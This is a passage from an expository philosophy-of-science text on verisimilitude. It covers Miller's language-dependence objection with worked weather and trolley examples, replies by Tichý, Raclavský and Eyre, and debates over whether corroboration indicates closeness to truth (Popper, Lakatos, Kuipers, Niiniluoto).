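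- Independence: the combined order of A and B depends only on how the two rankings order A and B, and not on any other theory.
- Non-dictatorship: neither ranking always prevails over the other.

Zwart and Franssen proved that no rule meets all three conditions. This does not follow directly from Arrow's theorem, because the theorem assumes that voters can disagree in every possible way, and content and likeness cannot. For example, if likeness ranks C above A and A above B, content never ranks A above B and B above C. They therefore had to show that enough disagreements remain for the proof to work.

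Three statements about the weather show how part of the proof works. Let A be "cold, dry and still", B "hot, rainy and windy, or else cold and dry", and C "cold". From highest to lowest, content ranks them A, B, C, and likeness ranks them B, C, A. Suppose the rule treats two statements as tied whenever the rankings disagree about them. Then A ties with B and A ties with C, so B must tie with C. But both rankings place B above C, so the rule violates Unanimity. A rule that always follows content in such conflicts, or always follows likeness, avoids this contradiction, but other examples show that it must then follow the same ranking in every case.

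The theorem applies only to rules that ignore the size of the differences. The rescaled min-sum measure takes size into account. It agrees with the likeness ranking in placing "cold" (0.50) above "cold, dry and still" (0.63), but with the content ranking in placing "cold and dry" (0.54) above "cold or dry or still" (0.67). The two rankings conflict in the same way in both cases, so a rule that used only the rankings would have to resolve both alike. The rescaled measure again requires a choice of weights.

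Zwart and Franssen recommend letting context decide how much content and likeness matter. Suppose a classroom holds 21 students, all female. "There are 20 students" is nearer to the truth than "there are 19". But "there are 20 students, all male" may be farther from the truth than "there are 19 students, all female", depending on what the listener wants to know.

Popper had made a similar suggestion after his definition was refuted. In the second edition of *Objective Knowledge*, he proposed relating verisimilitude to the problems that theories are meant to solve. *A note on verisimilitude and relativization to problems* (1990) shows that his version, like the original definition, fails because it can compare two theories only if one of them is true. Zwart and Franssen's recommendation does not depend on Popper's version, but their recommendation means that there is no single answer to how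 near a theory is to the truth.

Schurz and Weingartner argue that the impossibility theorem holds for accounts based on possible worlds but not for accounts based on consequences. Popper compared theories by what follows from them. Schurz and Weingartner object that Zwart and Franssen's content ranking, which is based on possible states, is not faithful to Popper and violates four of his basic intuitions. They argue that content and likeness agree if we compare relevant consequences instead.

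In the example of the prisoners' weather, the content ranking places "cold, dry and still" above "cold" because it entails additional truths such as "it is dry or hot". Once we leave out such consequences, all the extra claims of "cold, dry and still" are false, so it has more falsity content than "cold" but no more truth content. The likeness ranking also places "cold" nearer to the truth, so the two rankings no longer conflict.

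The reply is right about Popper's intentions, and it removes the conflicts caused by contrived consequences. But it does not reconcile every intuition about content with every intuition about likeness, because Cevolani and Festa also start from consequences, and their measure violates Popper's principle about stronger truths. In *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, Oddie also disputes the division of definitions into two camps and follows Schurz in treating the consequence approach as a third.

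### Laws, probabilities and truthmakers

Most scientific laws relate quantities, so the likeness approach needs a distance between curves as well as between lists of yes-or-no facts. Niiniluoto defines this distance by adding up the gaps between the values that two laws give over the range in which they apply. This measure can rank Kepler's ellipses nearer to the truth than Copernicus's circles, because the ellipses give more accurate planetary positions.

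The size of the gap between a law's predictions and the true values does not capture everything, however. Suppose a spring stretches by exactly one centimetre for each kilogram hung from it. One false law adds a constant error of 0.1 centimetres. Another predicts a stretch that swings rapidly above and below the correct value, by up to 0.1 centimetres, as the weight increases. The average error is 0.1 centimetres for the first law and about 0.064 for the second, yet the second implies that adding weight sometimes makes the spring shorter. One remedy is to compare the slopes of the curves as well as their heights, but then we have to decide how much each should count.

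Other recent work concerns probabilistic laws. If the true chance of rain tomorrow is 70 per cent, a forecast of 60 per cent is nearer to the truth than one of 20 per cent, although tomorrow's weather could not refute either. Cevolani and Festa (2021) propose a unified account of approaching probabilistic and non-probabilistic truths, which connects verisimilitude with the distance between probabilities.

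Fine, who defended Popper's definition as a Pareto criterion, also gives his own account in *Verisimilitude and Truthmaking*. In truthmaker semantics, a statement's content consists of the states that make it true and contain nothing irrelevant. The heat alone makes "it is hot" true, whereas the definitions above represent that statement by four complete states of the weather. Truthmaker semantics can also distinguish logically equivalent statements, while the other definitions always give them the same verisimilitude. For example, "hot and rainy, or hot and dry" is true in the same cases as "hot", but rain or its absence is part of what makes it true.

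### What the definitions agree on

All the later definitions allow one false theory to be nearer to the truth than another. They also agree that adding a true basic claim to a list of true basic claims brings the list nearer to the truth, so "hot and rainy" is nearer than "hot" in every column of the table. Cevolani and Festa report that every approach except the content approach also counts dropping a claim from a list of entirely false ones as an improvement, as in moving from "cold and dry" to "cold". On Niiniluoto's measure, whether this is an improvement depends on the weights.

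The definitions disagree about theories that contain "or". Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and compare the false statement "cold" with the weaker false statement "cold or still". The states that "cold" allows contain 2 mistakes on average, while those that "cold or still" allows contain 1.83, so Oddie's measure places the weaker statement nearer to the truth. Schurz and Weingartner agree, because the weaker statement commits a person to a smaller falsehood. Niiniluoto disagrees. The best state that each statement allows contains one mistake, so in his view the weaker statement is no closer to being true, and it is less informative.

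## Whether closeness to the truth depends on the choice of language

Most of the later definitions of verisimilitude, including the likeness measures, rely on a list of basic statements. In the 1974 paper in which he refuted Popper's definition, David Miller also argued that this makes the results depend on which statements a language treats as basic. Choosing different basic statements can reverse which of two theories counts as closer to the truth, even though the theories and the facts stay the same.

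### Minnesotan and arizonan weather

Miller kept the word "hot" from Tichý's weather language and replaced "rainy" and "windy" with "minnesotan" and "arizonan". Weather is minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

Suppose again that it is hot, rainy and windy, and therefore also minnesotan and arizonan. The prisoner who guesses "cold, rainy and windy" makes one mistake in the old vocabulary. But cold, rainy weather is not minnesotan, and cold, windy weather is not arizonan, so in the new vocabulary his guess is "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan", which is wrong on every point. His cellmate's guess, "cold, dry and still", becomes "cold, minnesotan and arizonan", which contains one mistake.

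| Guess | Mistakes | Same guess in the new vocabulary | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | Hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Hot, rainy, still | 1 | Hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 1 |
| Hot, dry, windy | 1 | Hot, not minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |
| Hot, dry, still | 2 | Hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, rainy, still | 2 | Cold, not minnesotan, arizonan | 2 |
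| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The new vocabulary changes the number of mistakes in only two of the eight complete descriptions, but it affects vaguer statements too. The true statement "rainy" has an average distance from the truth of 1 in the old vocabulary and 1.5 in the new one, the same average as a logical truth. The new vocabulary also swaps the prisoners' scores of 1/3 and −1 on the measure that subtracts the share of false basic claims from the share of true ones.

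Other vocabularies do the same for other guesses. "Hot, rainy and still" is wrong only about the wind. If our basic statements are instead "it is windy", "it is windy if and only if it is hot" and "it is windy if and only if it is rainy", the guess is wrong about all three.

Miller's words can be defined in terms of the ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones can be defined in terms of his. Weather is rainy if and only if it is "hot if and only if minnesotan", and windy if and only if it is "hot if and only if arizonan". Someone who had grown up with Miller's words would find "rainy" the compound one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this symmetry defeats the objection that "minnesotan" is a compound of two simpler ideas, and any objection to the new words has to come from outside logic.

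The difficulty lies in which properties we count, and it remains even in a single language that contains all five words. Ordinary translation doesn't cause it, since French has its own words for "rainy" and "windy".

### Measured quantities

Miller extended the argument to numerical predictions in *The accuracy of predictions* (1975). Suppose x and y are the velocities of two trolleys on a straight track, with motion to the right counted as positive, and both trolleys are at rest. Theory A predicts velocities of 1 and −1, and theory B predicts 2 and 2, so A is nearer to the truth about each trolley. Now let u = x − y and v = 2x − y. The true values of u and v are both 0. Theory A predicts 2 and 3 for them, and theory B predicts 0 and 2, so B is nearer to the truth about each of these quantities.

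| Quantity | True value | A's prediction | B's prediction | Nearer theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | A |
| y | 0 | −1 | 2 | A |
| u = x − y | 0 | 2 | 0 | B |
| v = 2x − y | 0 | 3 | 2 | B |

B is nearer the truth on both of the new quantities. The two pairs of numbers contain the same information, since we can recover the velocities from u and v using x = v − u and y = v − 2u. The order changes because B's errors about the two trolleys are equal and in the same direction, so they cancel when we subtract, while A's errors are in opposite directions and add up.

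Popper published a similar example, using Miller's recipe, in the second edition of *Objective Knowledge*. Fitelson (2011) reproduces it in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*. The true values of two quantities, m and n, are 0 and 1. One theory predicts 0.15 and 1.225, and a better one predicts 0.1 and 1. The new quantities are j = n − 2m and k = 2n − 3m, whose true values are 1 and 2. The first theory predicts 0.925 and 2 for these, and the second predicts 0.8 and 1.7, so the first is now closer on both. The formulas for converting back, m = k − 2j and n = 2k − 3j, are the same with the letters exchanged, so simplicity of arithmetic doesn't favour the original pair either.

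Theory A makes a prediction about u whether or not its supporters state one, because anyone who asserts that the velocities are 1 and −1 is committed to a difference of 2. Formulas of this kind can reverse the order of A and B whatever the numbers, unless one theory's errors are a fixed multiple of the other's. If B had predicted 2 and −2, its errors would have been exactly twice A's, and it would also have been twice as wrong about u and v.

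The argument threatens the likeness measures and also any ranking of Kepler above Copernicus for predictive accuracy, because a theory that is more accurate about one set of quantities need not be more accurate about another. Fitelson applies a variant of the argument to degrees of belief. Suppose that someone believes a statement to degree 1/2 and its negation to degree 1/4. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the degrees 5/8 and 3/8 are nearer to the truth whether the statement is true or false. The philosopher James Joyce used results of this kind to argue that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Fitelson constructs two other quantities, which can be defined from the original pair and vice versa, and shows that the original beliefs are nearer to the truth about these quantities in both cases.

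Miller concluded that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. In *Some hard questions for critical rationalism* (2014), he still lists approximation to the truth among the problems for which Popper's followers have no account as clear as their solution to the problem of induction.

### Natural properties

One reply is that some properties mark real divisions in nature and others are artificial. Rain wets the ground whether the day is hot or cold, but minnesotan weather wets it only on hot days, so being minnesotan does not seem to have any effect of its own. If closeness to the truth depends on agreement about genuine properties, we should count mistakes about rain and wind, and the cold, rainy and windy guess is nearer after all.

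This is the most straightforward way to keep a single ranking, but it requires realists to believe both that the world exists independently of our beliefs and that the difference between genuine properties and the others we can define is part of that world. Some realists accept this, including the philosopher David Armstrong, who held that developed science gives our best guess about which properties are genuine. On that view, the genuine properties may be those of fundamental physics, and it is unclear how to count mistakes about rain in terms of properties so remote from the weather.

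The reply also makes closeness to the truth harder to know, since we cannot tell which mistakes to count without knowing which properties are genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that evidence could help, for example if genuine properties are the ones involved in causal relations. But the test of wet ground already assumes that "wet" is not an artificial word. A speaker of Miller's language could redescribe the ground as well, so the defender has to hold that one description fits the causal relations better.

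Even if we grant all this, two natural quantities can give different rankings of the same guesses. Suppose a square lawn has sides of 4 metres, and one person guesses 2 metres and another 5.5. The guess of 5.5 is closer to the true length, since it is wrong by 1.5 metres instead of 2. But the true area is 16 square metres, and the guesses imply areas of 4 and 30.25, so the guess of 2 metres is closer to the true area. Neither length nor area is an artificial quantity. The appeal to nature therefore answers the "minnesotan" example more easily than it answers the general problem.

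### Whether the two vocabularies express the same propositions

Tichý answered Miller by denying that the two descriptions are equivalent. As Raclavský explains in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, Tichý took a possible state to be an assignment of "true" or "false" to the basic properties of a language, and a proposition to be whatever divides those states into those where it holds and those where it does not. A language whose basic properties are "rainy" and "windy" therefore has different possible states from one whose basic properties are "minnesotan" and "arizonan", and no proposition can be expressed in both.

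Graham Oddie's version of the reply depends on which states are neighbours. In the old vocabulary, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" differ in one respect, so they are neighbours. Their supposed translations, "hot, minnesotan and arizonan" and "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan", differ in every respect, so they are not neighbours. If each sentence meant the same as its translation, the same two states would both be and not be neighbours. So at least one of the translations must fail. Fine's truthmaker account of verisimilitude includes a similar reply.

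Tichý allowed that someone could introduce "minnesotan" into the old language as an abbreviation, but said that we must then expand the abbreviations before counting mistakes. "Cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan" then means "cold, rainy and windy" and contains one mistake. So either the new words are abbreviations and the order does not change, or they belong to a different language and the two languages share no proposition whose distance from the truth could change.

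The argument is valid, but its premise is doubtful. It assumes that being neighbours belongs to the states themselves, whereas Miller holds that it belongs only to our way of describing them. Raclavský admits that the weather is the same whichever description we use, but answers that a possible state is a conceptual grasp of the world, not a piece of it. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2008), his last rejoinder to Raclavský, Miller compares the two vocabularies to two ways of setting out the theory of order. One starts from "less than" and defines "less than or equal to", and the other does the reverse. Mathematicians regard the two versions as interchangeable, which would be a mistake if a different choice of basic terms always produced different propositions.

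Raclavský also compares Miller's demand to a requirement that a distance have the same number in metres as in yards. The comparison fails because Miller's complaint is about how theories are ranked, and changing from metres to yards never changes which of two guesses about a distance is better.

The more serious problem with the reply is that it prevents comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two groups of researchers who face the same weather with different vocabularies. One group conjectures "cold, rainy and windy" and is close to the truth, while the other conjectures the supposed equivalent in Miller's vocabulary and is far from it. Raclavský accepts that verisimilitude is relative to a system of concepts, and that no system is privileged. But Popper needed to compare theories that differ in their concepts. Mass and velocity do not mean quite the same in Newton's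 theory as in Einstein's, so if different basic concepts always produce different propositions, it is hard to say that Einstein's theory is nearer to the same truth. To avoid this, a realist has to add that some systems of concepts are better than others, which brings back the appeal to nature.

### The purpose of an inquiry

A more modest reply is that which quantities matter depends on the question being asked. Someone buying a fence for the square lawn needs its perimeter, for which 5.5 metres is the better guess, while someone buying turf needs its area, for which 2 metres is better. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether the trolleys will collide needs only u, their relative velocity. Theory B is exactly right about u, although it is badly wrong about each trolley. Niiniluoto takes a similar view when he makes degrees of verisimilitude relative to systems of concepts.

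This describes well how people judge accuracy in practice, and it need not make the judgement subjective. Once the buyer has chosen turf, the sizes of the errors depend only on the lawn and the guesses. However, it means abandoning the idea that one theory can be nearer to the truth than another without qualification. If physicists' interests change along with their theories, each generation may be nearer to the truth than its predecessors by its own standard but further from it by theirs. This matters little when one theory is better on every quantity that anybody has a reason to ask about, because reversing the ranking then requires a pair of quantities like u and v, and nobody has any obvious use for v. Even then, the claim of progress is partly about which questions people ask, as well as about the world.

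### Measurement error

The meteorologist John Eyre (2023) proposes in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* that the order stays the same under translation if we take measurement error into account. He considers quantities like the velocities of the trolleys. Suppose instruments measure x and y with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. A natural measure of misfit is the sum of a theory's squared errors in x and y, which is 1 + 1 = 2 for theory A and 4 + 4 = 8 for theory B.

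The errors in u and v have a correlation of about 0.95, because an error in measuring either x or y changes both in the same direction. It would therefore be very surprising to find u exactly right and v wrong by 2, as theory B implies. The standard formula for correlated errors again gives misfits of 2 for A and 8 for B, so A still fits better.

In *Corroboration and uncertainty* (2024), Eyre treats the weather in the same way. He codes hot as 1 and cold as −1, and codes rain and wind similarly. "Minnesotan" becomes the product of the numbers for heat and rain. If the errors in heat, rain and wind are equal and independent, the guess "cold, rainy and windy" has a misfit of 4 in both vocabularies, and the guess "cold, dry and still" has a misfit of 12.

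The mathematics is sound, and the advice is good for anyone comparing predictions with data. But Eyre concedes that a different assumption about the errors reverses the result. If the errors in heat, "minnesotan" and "arizonan" are equal and independent, Miller's order is correct. A different assumption also reverses the result for the trolleys. If one instrument measures both velocities and its zero drifts, the errors in x and y might have a correlation of 0.8. The misfit is then 10 for A and about 4.4 for B, and B fits better whichever quantities we use.

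This is reasonable for corroboration, because how well a theory agrees with observations depends on how people made them. But it is a serious drawback for verisimilitude, because a new instrument could change which of two theories is nearer to the truth. Eyre accepts this consequence and doubts that a notion of verisimilitude that never changes with time is of any use to science.

### Definitions that escape the objection

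Translation preserves truth values and logical relations, so definitions of closeness to the truth that use only these give the same verdicts in the old and new vocabularies. Popper's comparison of true and false consequences is one such definition, and the comparison by truth content alone is another. Miller's symmetric difference also gives the same verdicts, because translation pairs the eight states one to one and so leaves the number of wrongly allowed or excluded states unchanged.

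This helps little, because none of the three ranks the first prisoner's guess above his cellmate's. Popper's numerical measure is less secure, because it depends on logical probability. In the weather example, the measure is independent of the choice of language if all eight states are equally probable in both vocabularies, but in the lawn example it is not, because logic does not settle whether to treat lengths or areas as equally probable.

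Any definition of closeness to the truth that gives the same result in every vocabulary can depend only on a theory's truth value and the number of states it allows. For any way of rearranging the seven false states of the weather, we can define three basic properties that produce it, as "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan" swap "cold, rainy and windy" with "cold, dry and still". If two theories allow the same number of states, and either both allow the actual state or neither does, some rearrangement turns the states that one allows into the states that the other allows. The definition must therefore give both theories the same score.

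The two prisoners' guesses are both false, and each allows one state, so every such definition ranks them equally. Anyone who thinks that "cold, rainy and windy" is nearer to the truth must hold that "rainy" and "windy" are better words for judging this than "minnesotan" and "arizonan", either because of how the world is or because of what people want to know about it.

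## Whether corroboration is a sign of verisimilitude

Because we don't have the whole truth, we can't compare two theories with it to find out which is nearer. Scientists do have a record of how each theory has fared in tests. They can choose between theories by closeness to the truth only if that record is a sign of which theory is closer, and Popper held that it is.

### Popper's claim

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper distinguished what it means for one theory to be nearer to the truth than another from how anyone can know that it is. His definition covered only the meaning. He said that he could only guess whether one theory was nearer to the truth, but that he could examine the guess critically, and that if it withstood severe criticism, he would count this as a good critical reason in its favour.

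A new theory may pass tests that an older one failed and later be refuted itself. Popper thought that its earlier success could still be a good indication that the older theory has more falsity content and no more truth content than the new one, so scientists may go on preferring the new theory. He added that such preferences are fairly stable. For example, the observations that refuted Newton's theory gave no support to Kepler's laws, because they either had no bearing on those laws or, like Mercury's orbit, refuted them as well.

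Popper also required that a good new theory pass some tests of its new predictions. He imagined a series of theories, each of which explains everything its predecessor explained, explains the results that refuted its predecessor, and predicts new effects. If every theory in the series failed the first test of its new predictions, he thought we would rightly feel we were getting no nearer to the truth. A former student objected that this requirement brought back the idea of verifying theories, and Popper admitted there might be "a whiff of verification" in it.

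Popper stated the link more cautiously in *Objective Knowledge*. He held that a theory's degree of corroboration indicates only how its verisimilitude appears at a given time, compared with a rival's, and does not measure the verisimilitude itself. Newton's theory, for example, was far better corroborated in 1850 than it is now, but it was no nearer to the truth then.

Popper's main example was Einstein's theory of gravity. He argued that it answers every question Newton's theory answers, at least as precisely, and so was potentially the better theory before anybody tested it. It has also passed tests that Newton's theory failed, so Popper held that we have reason to conjecture that it is nearer to the truth, even if it is false. In a passage Johansson quotes, he denied that there can be a criterion for applying verisimilitude, any more than there is one for truth. Ranking Einstein's theory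 above Newton's is therefore also a conjecture, which physicists could withdraw after further tests.

Popper's formula for degree of corroboration, C, gives all refuted theories the same score, so it cannot provide the indication of verisimilitude he wanted. Agassi says that Popper developed the theory of verisimilitude because of some deficiency in the theory of corroboration, and this tie is an obvious candidate for that deficiency. For corroboration to be a sign of verisimilitude among refuted theories, it has to mean the detailed record of tests passed and failed, not the number C.

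### Lakatos's inductive principle

Imre Lakatos argued in *Popper on Demarcation and Induction* (1974) that inferring verisimilitude from corroboration requires a premise that Popper would not state. Under Popper's rules of method, scientists propose testable theories, drop the refuted ones and provisionally keep those that pass severe tests. Lakatos argued that people could follow these rules for their own sake, like the rules of chess, without supposing that the surviving theories are near the truth. He thought that even the most radical sceptic could accept everything in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*.

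The definition of verisimilitude gave science an aim, but scientists also need a way to tell whether they are getting closer to it. Popper held that a report of corroboration follows logically from a theory and the accepted test results. If so, it contains no information beyond them. The claim that Einstein's theory is nearer to the truth than Newton's goes beyond them, because it concerns all the consequences of both theories, including the untested ones. Lakatos concluded that Popper needed a further statement to connect corroboration to verisimilitude, and proposed that rising corroboration is a sign of rising verisimilitude. He called this an inductive principle and regarded it as a conjecture about the world that could be false.

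Lakatos compared corroboration to the birds above Columbus's ship, a sign that land might be near. He warned that the comparison is imperfect, because Columbus could sail on and find out whether land was there, but nobody can check a theory's test record against its actual distance from the truth.

Popper called himself an optimist because the verisimilitude of scientific theories *can* increase. Lakatos answered that a sceptic may agree, since Popper's claim implies only that our knowledge can grow without our knowing it. John Watkins, who defended Popper, had accepted that all empirical statements are equally uncertain, but he thought we can still have good reasons to prefer one to another. For example, we may have good reasons for claiming that one hypothesis is closer to the truth than its rival.

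Lakatos called this a contradiction. It does not seem to be one, because two statements can be equally certain to be false and still differ in how far they are from the truth, like "nine planets" and "nine billion planets". But "Einstein's theory is nearer to the truth than Newton's" is also a statement about the world that goes beyond the evidence. If all such statements are equally uncertain, it is as uncertain as the claim that Newton's theory is nearer. Watkins therefore has to explain why critical discussion favours one claim over the other.

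Popper's standard argument against a principle of induction is that any attempt to justify it leads either to an endless regress or to the claim that it is known independently of experience. Lakatos replied that this argument refutes only a principle that somebody claims to have proved. Scientists tentatively accept reports of test results without proof, and he saw no reason why they should not also tentatively accept that physics is nearer to the truth than astrology. He also saw no other way to separate Popper's view that knowledge is fallible from scepticism.

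Lakatos admitted that the principle was irrefutable, and that it explained why people play the game of science but did not help them improve its rules. He even said his disagreement with Popper was so small that it could look like a quibble about words.

### Popper's reply

Popper accepted part of the proposal. In an addendum that Lakatos quotes, he said that we can justify choosing a theory in the light of its corroboration, though we cannot justify it as true or probable. He explained corroboration as the present state of the discussion of the rival theories' verisimilitude, and he called this a positive solution to the problem of induction. Lakatos welcomed it but objected that Popper still treated corroboration as purely logical, and so still needed the principle.

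In a 1971 paper, Popper answered that the best-tested theory is the one that appears best in the light of critical discussion, and that he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted one. He added that no theory of knowledge should try to explain why we succeed in explaining things. He argued that even if our physics is true, it implies that almost all of the universe is empty space or chaotic matter, where nobody could acquire knowledge. A principle that made success probable everywhere would therefore explain too much.

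This is a good reason to reject a guarantee of success, but Lakatos had proposed only a conjecture about scientific method in our universe. The appeal to critical discussion does not supply the missing connection either, because even the most rational discussion covers only past tests.

Popper came closest to agreeing with Lakatos in his 1974 replies to his critics. He argued that if there were no truth in Einstein's theory, it would be a highly improbable coincidence for it to correctly predict very precise measurements that its predecessors did not. He said only realists could use this argument, and only if they also assumed that the world resembles modern theories more than superseded ones. In a note he conceded that there might be a "whiff" of inductivism in this.

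That assumption is very close to the principle Lakatos asked for, and Popper's argument does not work without it. Precise success would be surprising in a theory picked at random. But countless invented theories entail the same successful predictions as Einstein's, including one in which the law of gravity changes in 2100. The precision of those predictions therefore gives no reason to think that Einstein's theory is nearer to the truth than the invented ones.

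### The sceptics' dilemma

Some critics doubt that any principle could make verisimilitude useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of a dilemma to Larry Laudan, L. Jonathan Cohen and William Newton-Smith. If we can find out the truth, we do not need verisimilitude, and if we cannot, we also cannot find out how close our theories are to it, so the notion is useless in practice.

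Learning part of the truth brings us nearer to the whole truth only in special cases. Suppose someone believes that the solar system has either 7 planets or 100, when it has 8. She then learns, correctly, that there are more than 7, and concludes that there are 100. The two numbers she first allowed were wrong by 1 and 92, or 46.5 on average, and the one she has left is wrong by 92. Adding a truth to a false theory can therefore take it further from the truth, and people usually do not know whether the theory they start with is true.

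People can estimate what they cannot observe. A long series of tosses, for example, supports an estimate of a coin's chance of landing heads. Kuipers and Niiniluoto offer different accounts of how evidence could support an estimate of how close a theory is to the truth.

### Kuipers's success theorem

Kuipers counts one theory as at least as successful as another if every counterexample to the first is also a counterexample to the second, and the first entails every accepted law that the second entails. A counterexample is an observed case that the theory forbids. Kuipers proved that if a theory is at least as near to the truth as its rival, it is also at least as successful, provided that the accepted evidence is correct.

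The climate example that illustrated his definition of verisimilitude shows why. Only "hot, dry and still", "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" are physically possible in that climate. The narrow theory permits "hot, dry and still" and "cold, dry and still". The wider theory, which is nearer to the truth, also permits "hot, rainy and windy".

A hot, rainy and windy day would refute only the narrow theory, and a cold, rainy and windy day would refute both theories. No possible day would refute only the wider theory. Any law that favoured the narrow theory would have to rule out hot, rainy and windy weather, so it would be false.

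The general proof uses the same reasoning. The rival makes every mistake that the nearer theory makes. A genuine counterexample to the nearer theory reveals one of these shared mistakes, so it is a counterexample to the rival too. If the nearer theory fails to entail a true law, it permits something that the law rightly forbids. The rival permits the same thing, so it does not entail the law either.

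The theorem derives success from closeness to the truth, but scientists need to infer closeness from success. It does allow one deduction in that direction, that if the wider theory has been strictly more successful, the narrow theory cannot be at least as near to the truth. A single hot, rainy and windy day is enough to establish this.

Kuipers also treats "the wider theory is nearer to the truth" as a hypothesis that scientists can test, because it implies that the wider theory will do no worse than the narrow one on any aspect of the evidence. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)* (2024) describes the same kind of test for two refuted theories. If every result that refutes theory A also refutes theory B, and A makes some correct predictions that B does not, then the hypothesis that A is nearer to the truth has made a successful prediction. By Popper's own definition, no false theory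 can be nearer to the truth than another false theory, so the method needs a definition like Kuipers's.

The theorem involves no induction, and neither does the deduction that the less successful theory is not the nearer one to the truth. But it does not follow that the more successful theory is nearer, because each theory may contain mistakes that the other does not. For example, a loose theory might permit every kind of weather except "cold, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and still". If observers have seen one hot, dry and still day and one hot, rainy and windy day, the loose theory has no counterexamples and the narrow theory has one. Yet the loose theory contains five mistakes, since it permits four impossible kinds of weather and forbids one possible kind, while the narrow theory contains three.

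Observers might later accept the law that still days are always dry. The narrow theory entails this law and the loose theory does not, so neither would then be more successful. Anyone who had concluded after two days that the loose theory was nearer the truth would have been assuming that those days were representative of later evidence. Accepting the law also means generalizing from observed days to all days.

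Kuipers's recommendation to regard the more successful theory as closer to the truth therefore involves induction, unless he offers the result purely as a conjecture. As a conjecture, it improves on Lakatos's principle, because further evidence can refute the claim that a particular theory is closer to the truth than its rival. But a follower of Popper who keeps such a claim because it has survived tests must ask again whether corroboration is a sign of verisimilitude, since the claim's survival is only a record of past tests.

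### Expected verisimilitude

Niiniluoto proposed in 1977 that we estimate a theory's verisimilitude as we would estimate any unknown quantity. We list the complete descriptions of the world that might be the whole truth, C₁, C₂ and so on. We work out how near the theory would be to the truth if each of them were true, multiply each result by the probability of that description given the evidence, and add up the products:

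expected verisimilitude of h given e = sum over all i of [verisimilitude of h if Cᵢ is the truth] × p(Cᵢ|e)

Suppose we know only that the weather is rainy, and that the four remaining states are equally probable. For each of these states, the table shows how many mistakes each of two guesses would contain, both in the ordinary vocabulary and in Miller's, which replaces "rainy" and "windy" with "minnesotan" and "arizonan". Fewer mistakes mean greater verisimilitude.

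| Possible truth | "Cold, rainy, windy", ordinary words | "Cold, dry, windy", ordinary words | "Cold, rainy, windy", Miller's words | "Cold, dry, windy", Miller's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Hot, rainy, still | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cold, rainy, still | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected number of mistakes | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

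If we know that it is rainy, we can tell in the ordinary vocabulary that "cold, rainy and windy" is nearer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", without knowing whether it is hot or windy. The first guess makes one mistake fewer whatever the rest of the weather is, so the ranking does not depend on the probabilities. This refutes the claim that nobody can compare distances from an unknown truth. In Miller's vocabulary, however, we learn from the rain only that it is hot if and only if it is minnesotan, and our estimates for the two guesses come out equal. So we must decide which properties to count before we can estimate closeness to the truth.

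Expected verisimilitude can also rank theories we know to be false. If astronomers knew only that there were seven, eight or nine planets, each equally probable, then "ten planets" and "twenty planets" would both have a probability of zero, but their expected errors would be 2 and 12. Neither probability nor Popper's C reflects this difference.

Expected verisimilitude can also be higher for a bold claim than for a safe one. Suppose we know that it is rainy, and that heat and wind each have an independent probability of 0.9. "Hot, rainy and windy" then has a probability of 0.81 and an expected distance from the truth of 0.2. "Rainy" has a probability of 1, but its expected distance is 1 if we average over the states it allows. Popper wanted scientists to prefer informative theories to merely probable ones, and ranking these two claims by expected verisimilitude gives the same preference.

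According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an inquiry makes apparent progress when expected verisimilitude rises, and real progress when verisimilitude itself rises. This is close to Popper's statement that corroboration indicates how verisimilitude appears at a given time. But Niiniluoto's formula for expected verisimilitude contains p(Cᵢ|e), the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, which Popper refused to use to appraise theories.

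### What the link assumes

The example of the law that all copper bars expand when heated shows how much depends on these probabilities. The law's distance from the truth is defined here as the proportion of bars, in an unlimited supply, that do not expand. The table compares the law's expected distance with its degree of corroboration after a number of successful tests, under the two assumptions that Popper used to argue that laws have zero probability.

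| Successful tests | C, if all proportions were equally likely | Expected distance | C, if the bars are independent | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.01 | almost 1 | 0.50 |

If all proportions were equally likely beforehand, the expected distance after n successes is 1/(n + 2). Corroboration, C, is n/(n + 2), which equals 1 minus twice the expected distance. Corroboration is then a perfect sign of expected verisimilitude, which is almost what Popper hoped for, although the law's probability stays at zero throughout.

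If each bar independently has a probability of 1/2 of expanding, C rises even faster, but by our best estimate the law gets no nearer to the truth. However many bars have expanded, we should still expect half of the untested ones not to. A high degree of corroboration then gives us information only about the bars already tested.

C rises on both assumptions, so corroboration alone cannot show which is right. Popper assumed equally likely proportions only for reports about samples. To extend that assumption to the untested bars, he would have had to accept, at least as a conjecture, that tested cases are a guide to untested ones, as Lakatos had urged.

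## Whether a well-corroborated theory is the rational one to act on

A theorist can withdraw a wrong guess about which theory is nearest to the truth, but an engineer may already have used one to build a bridge that will fall down. In the first chapter of *Objective Knowledge*, Popper advised engineers to rely on no theory but to prefer the best-tested one as a basis for action.

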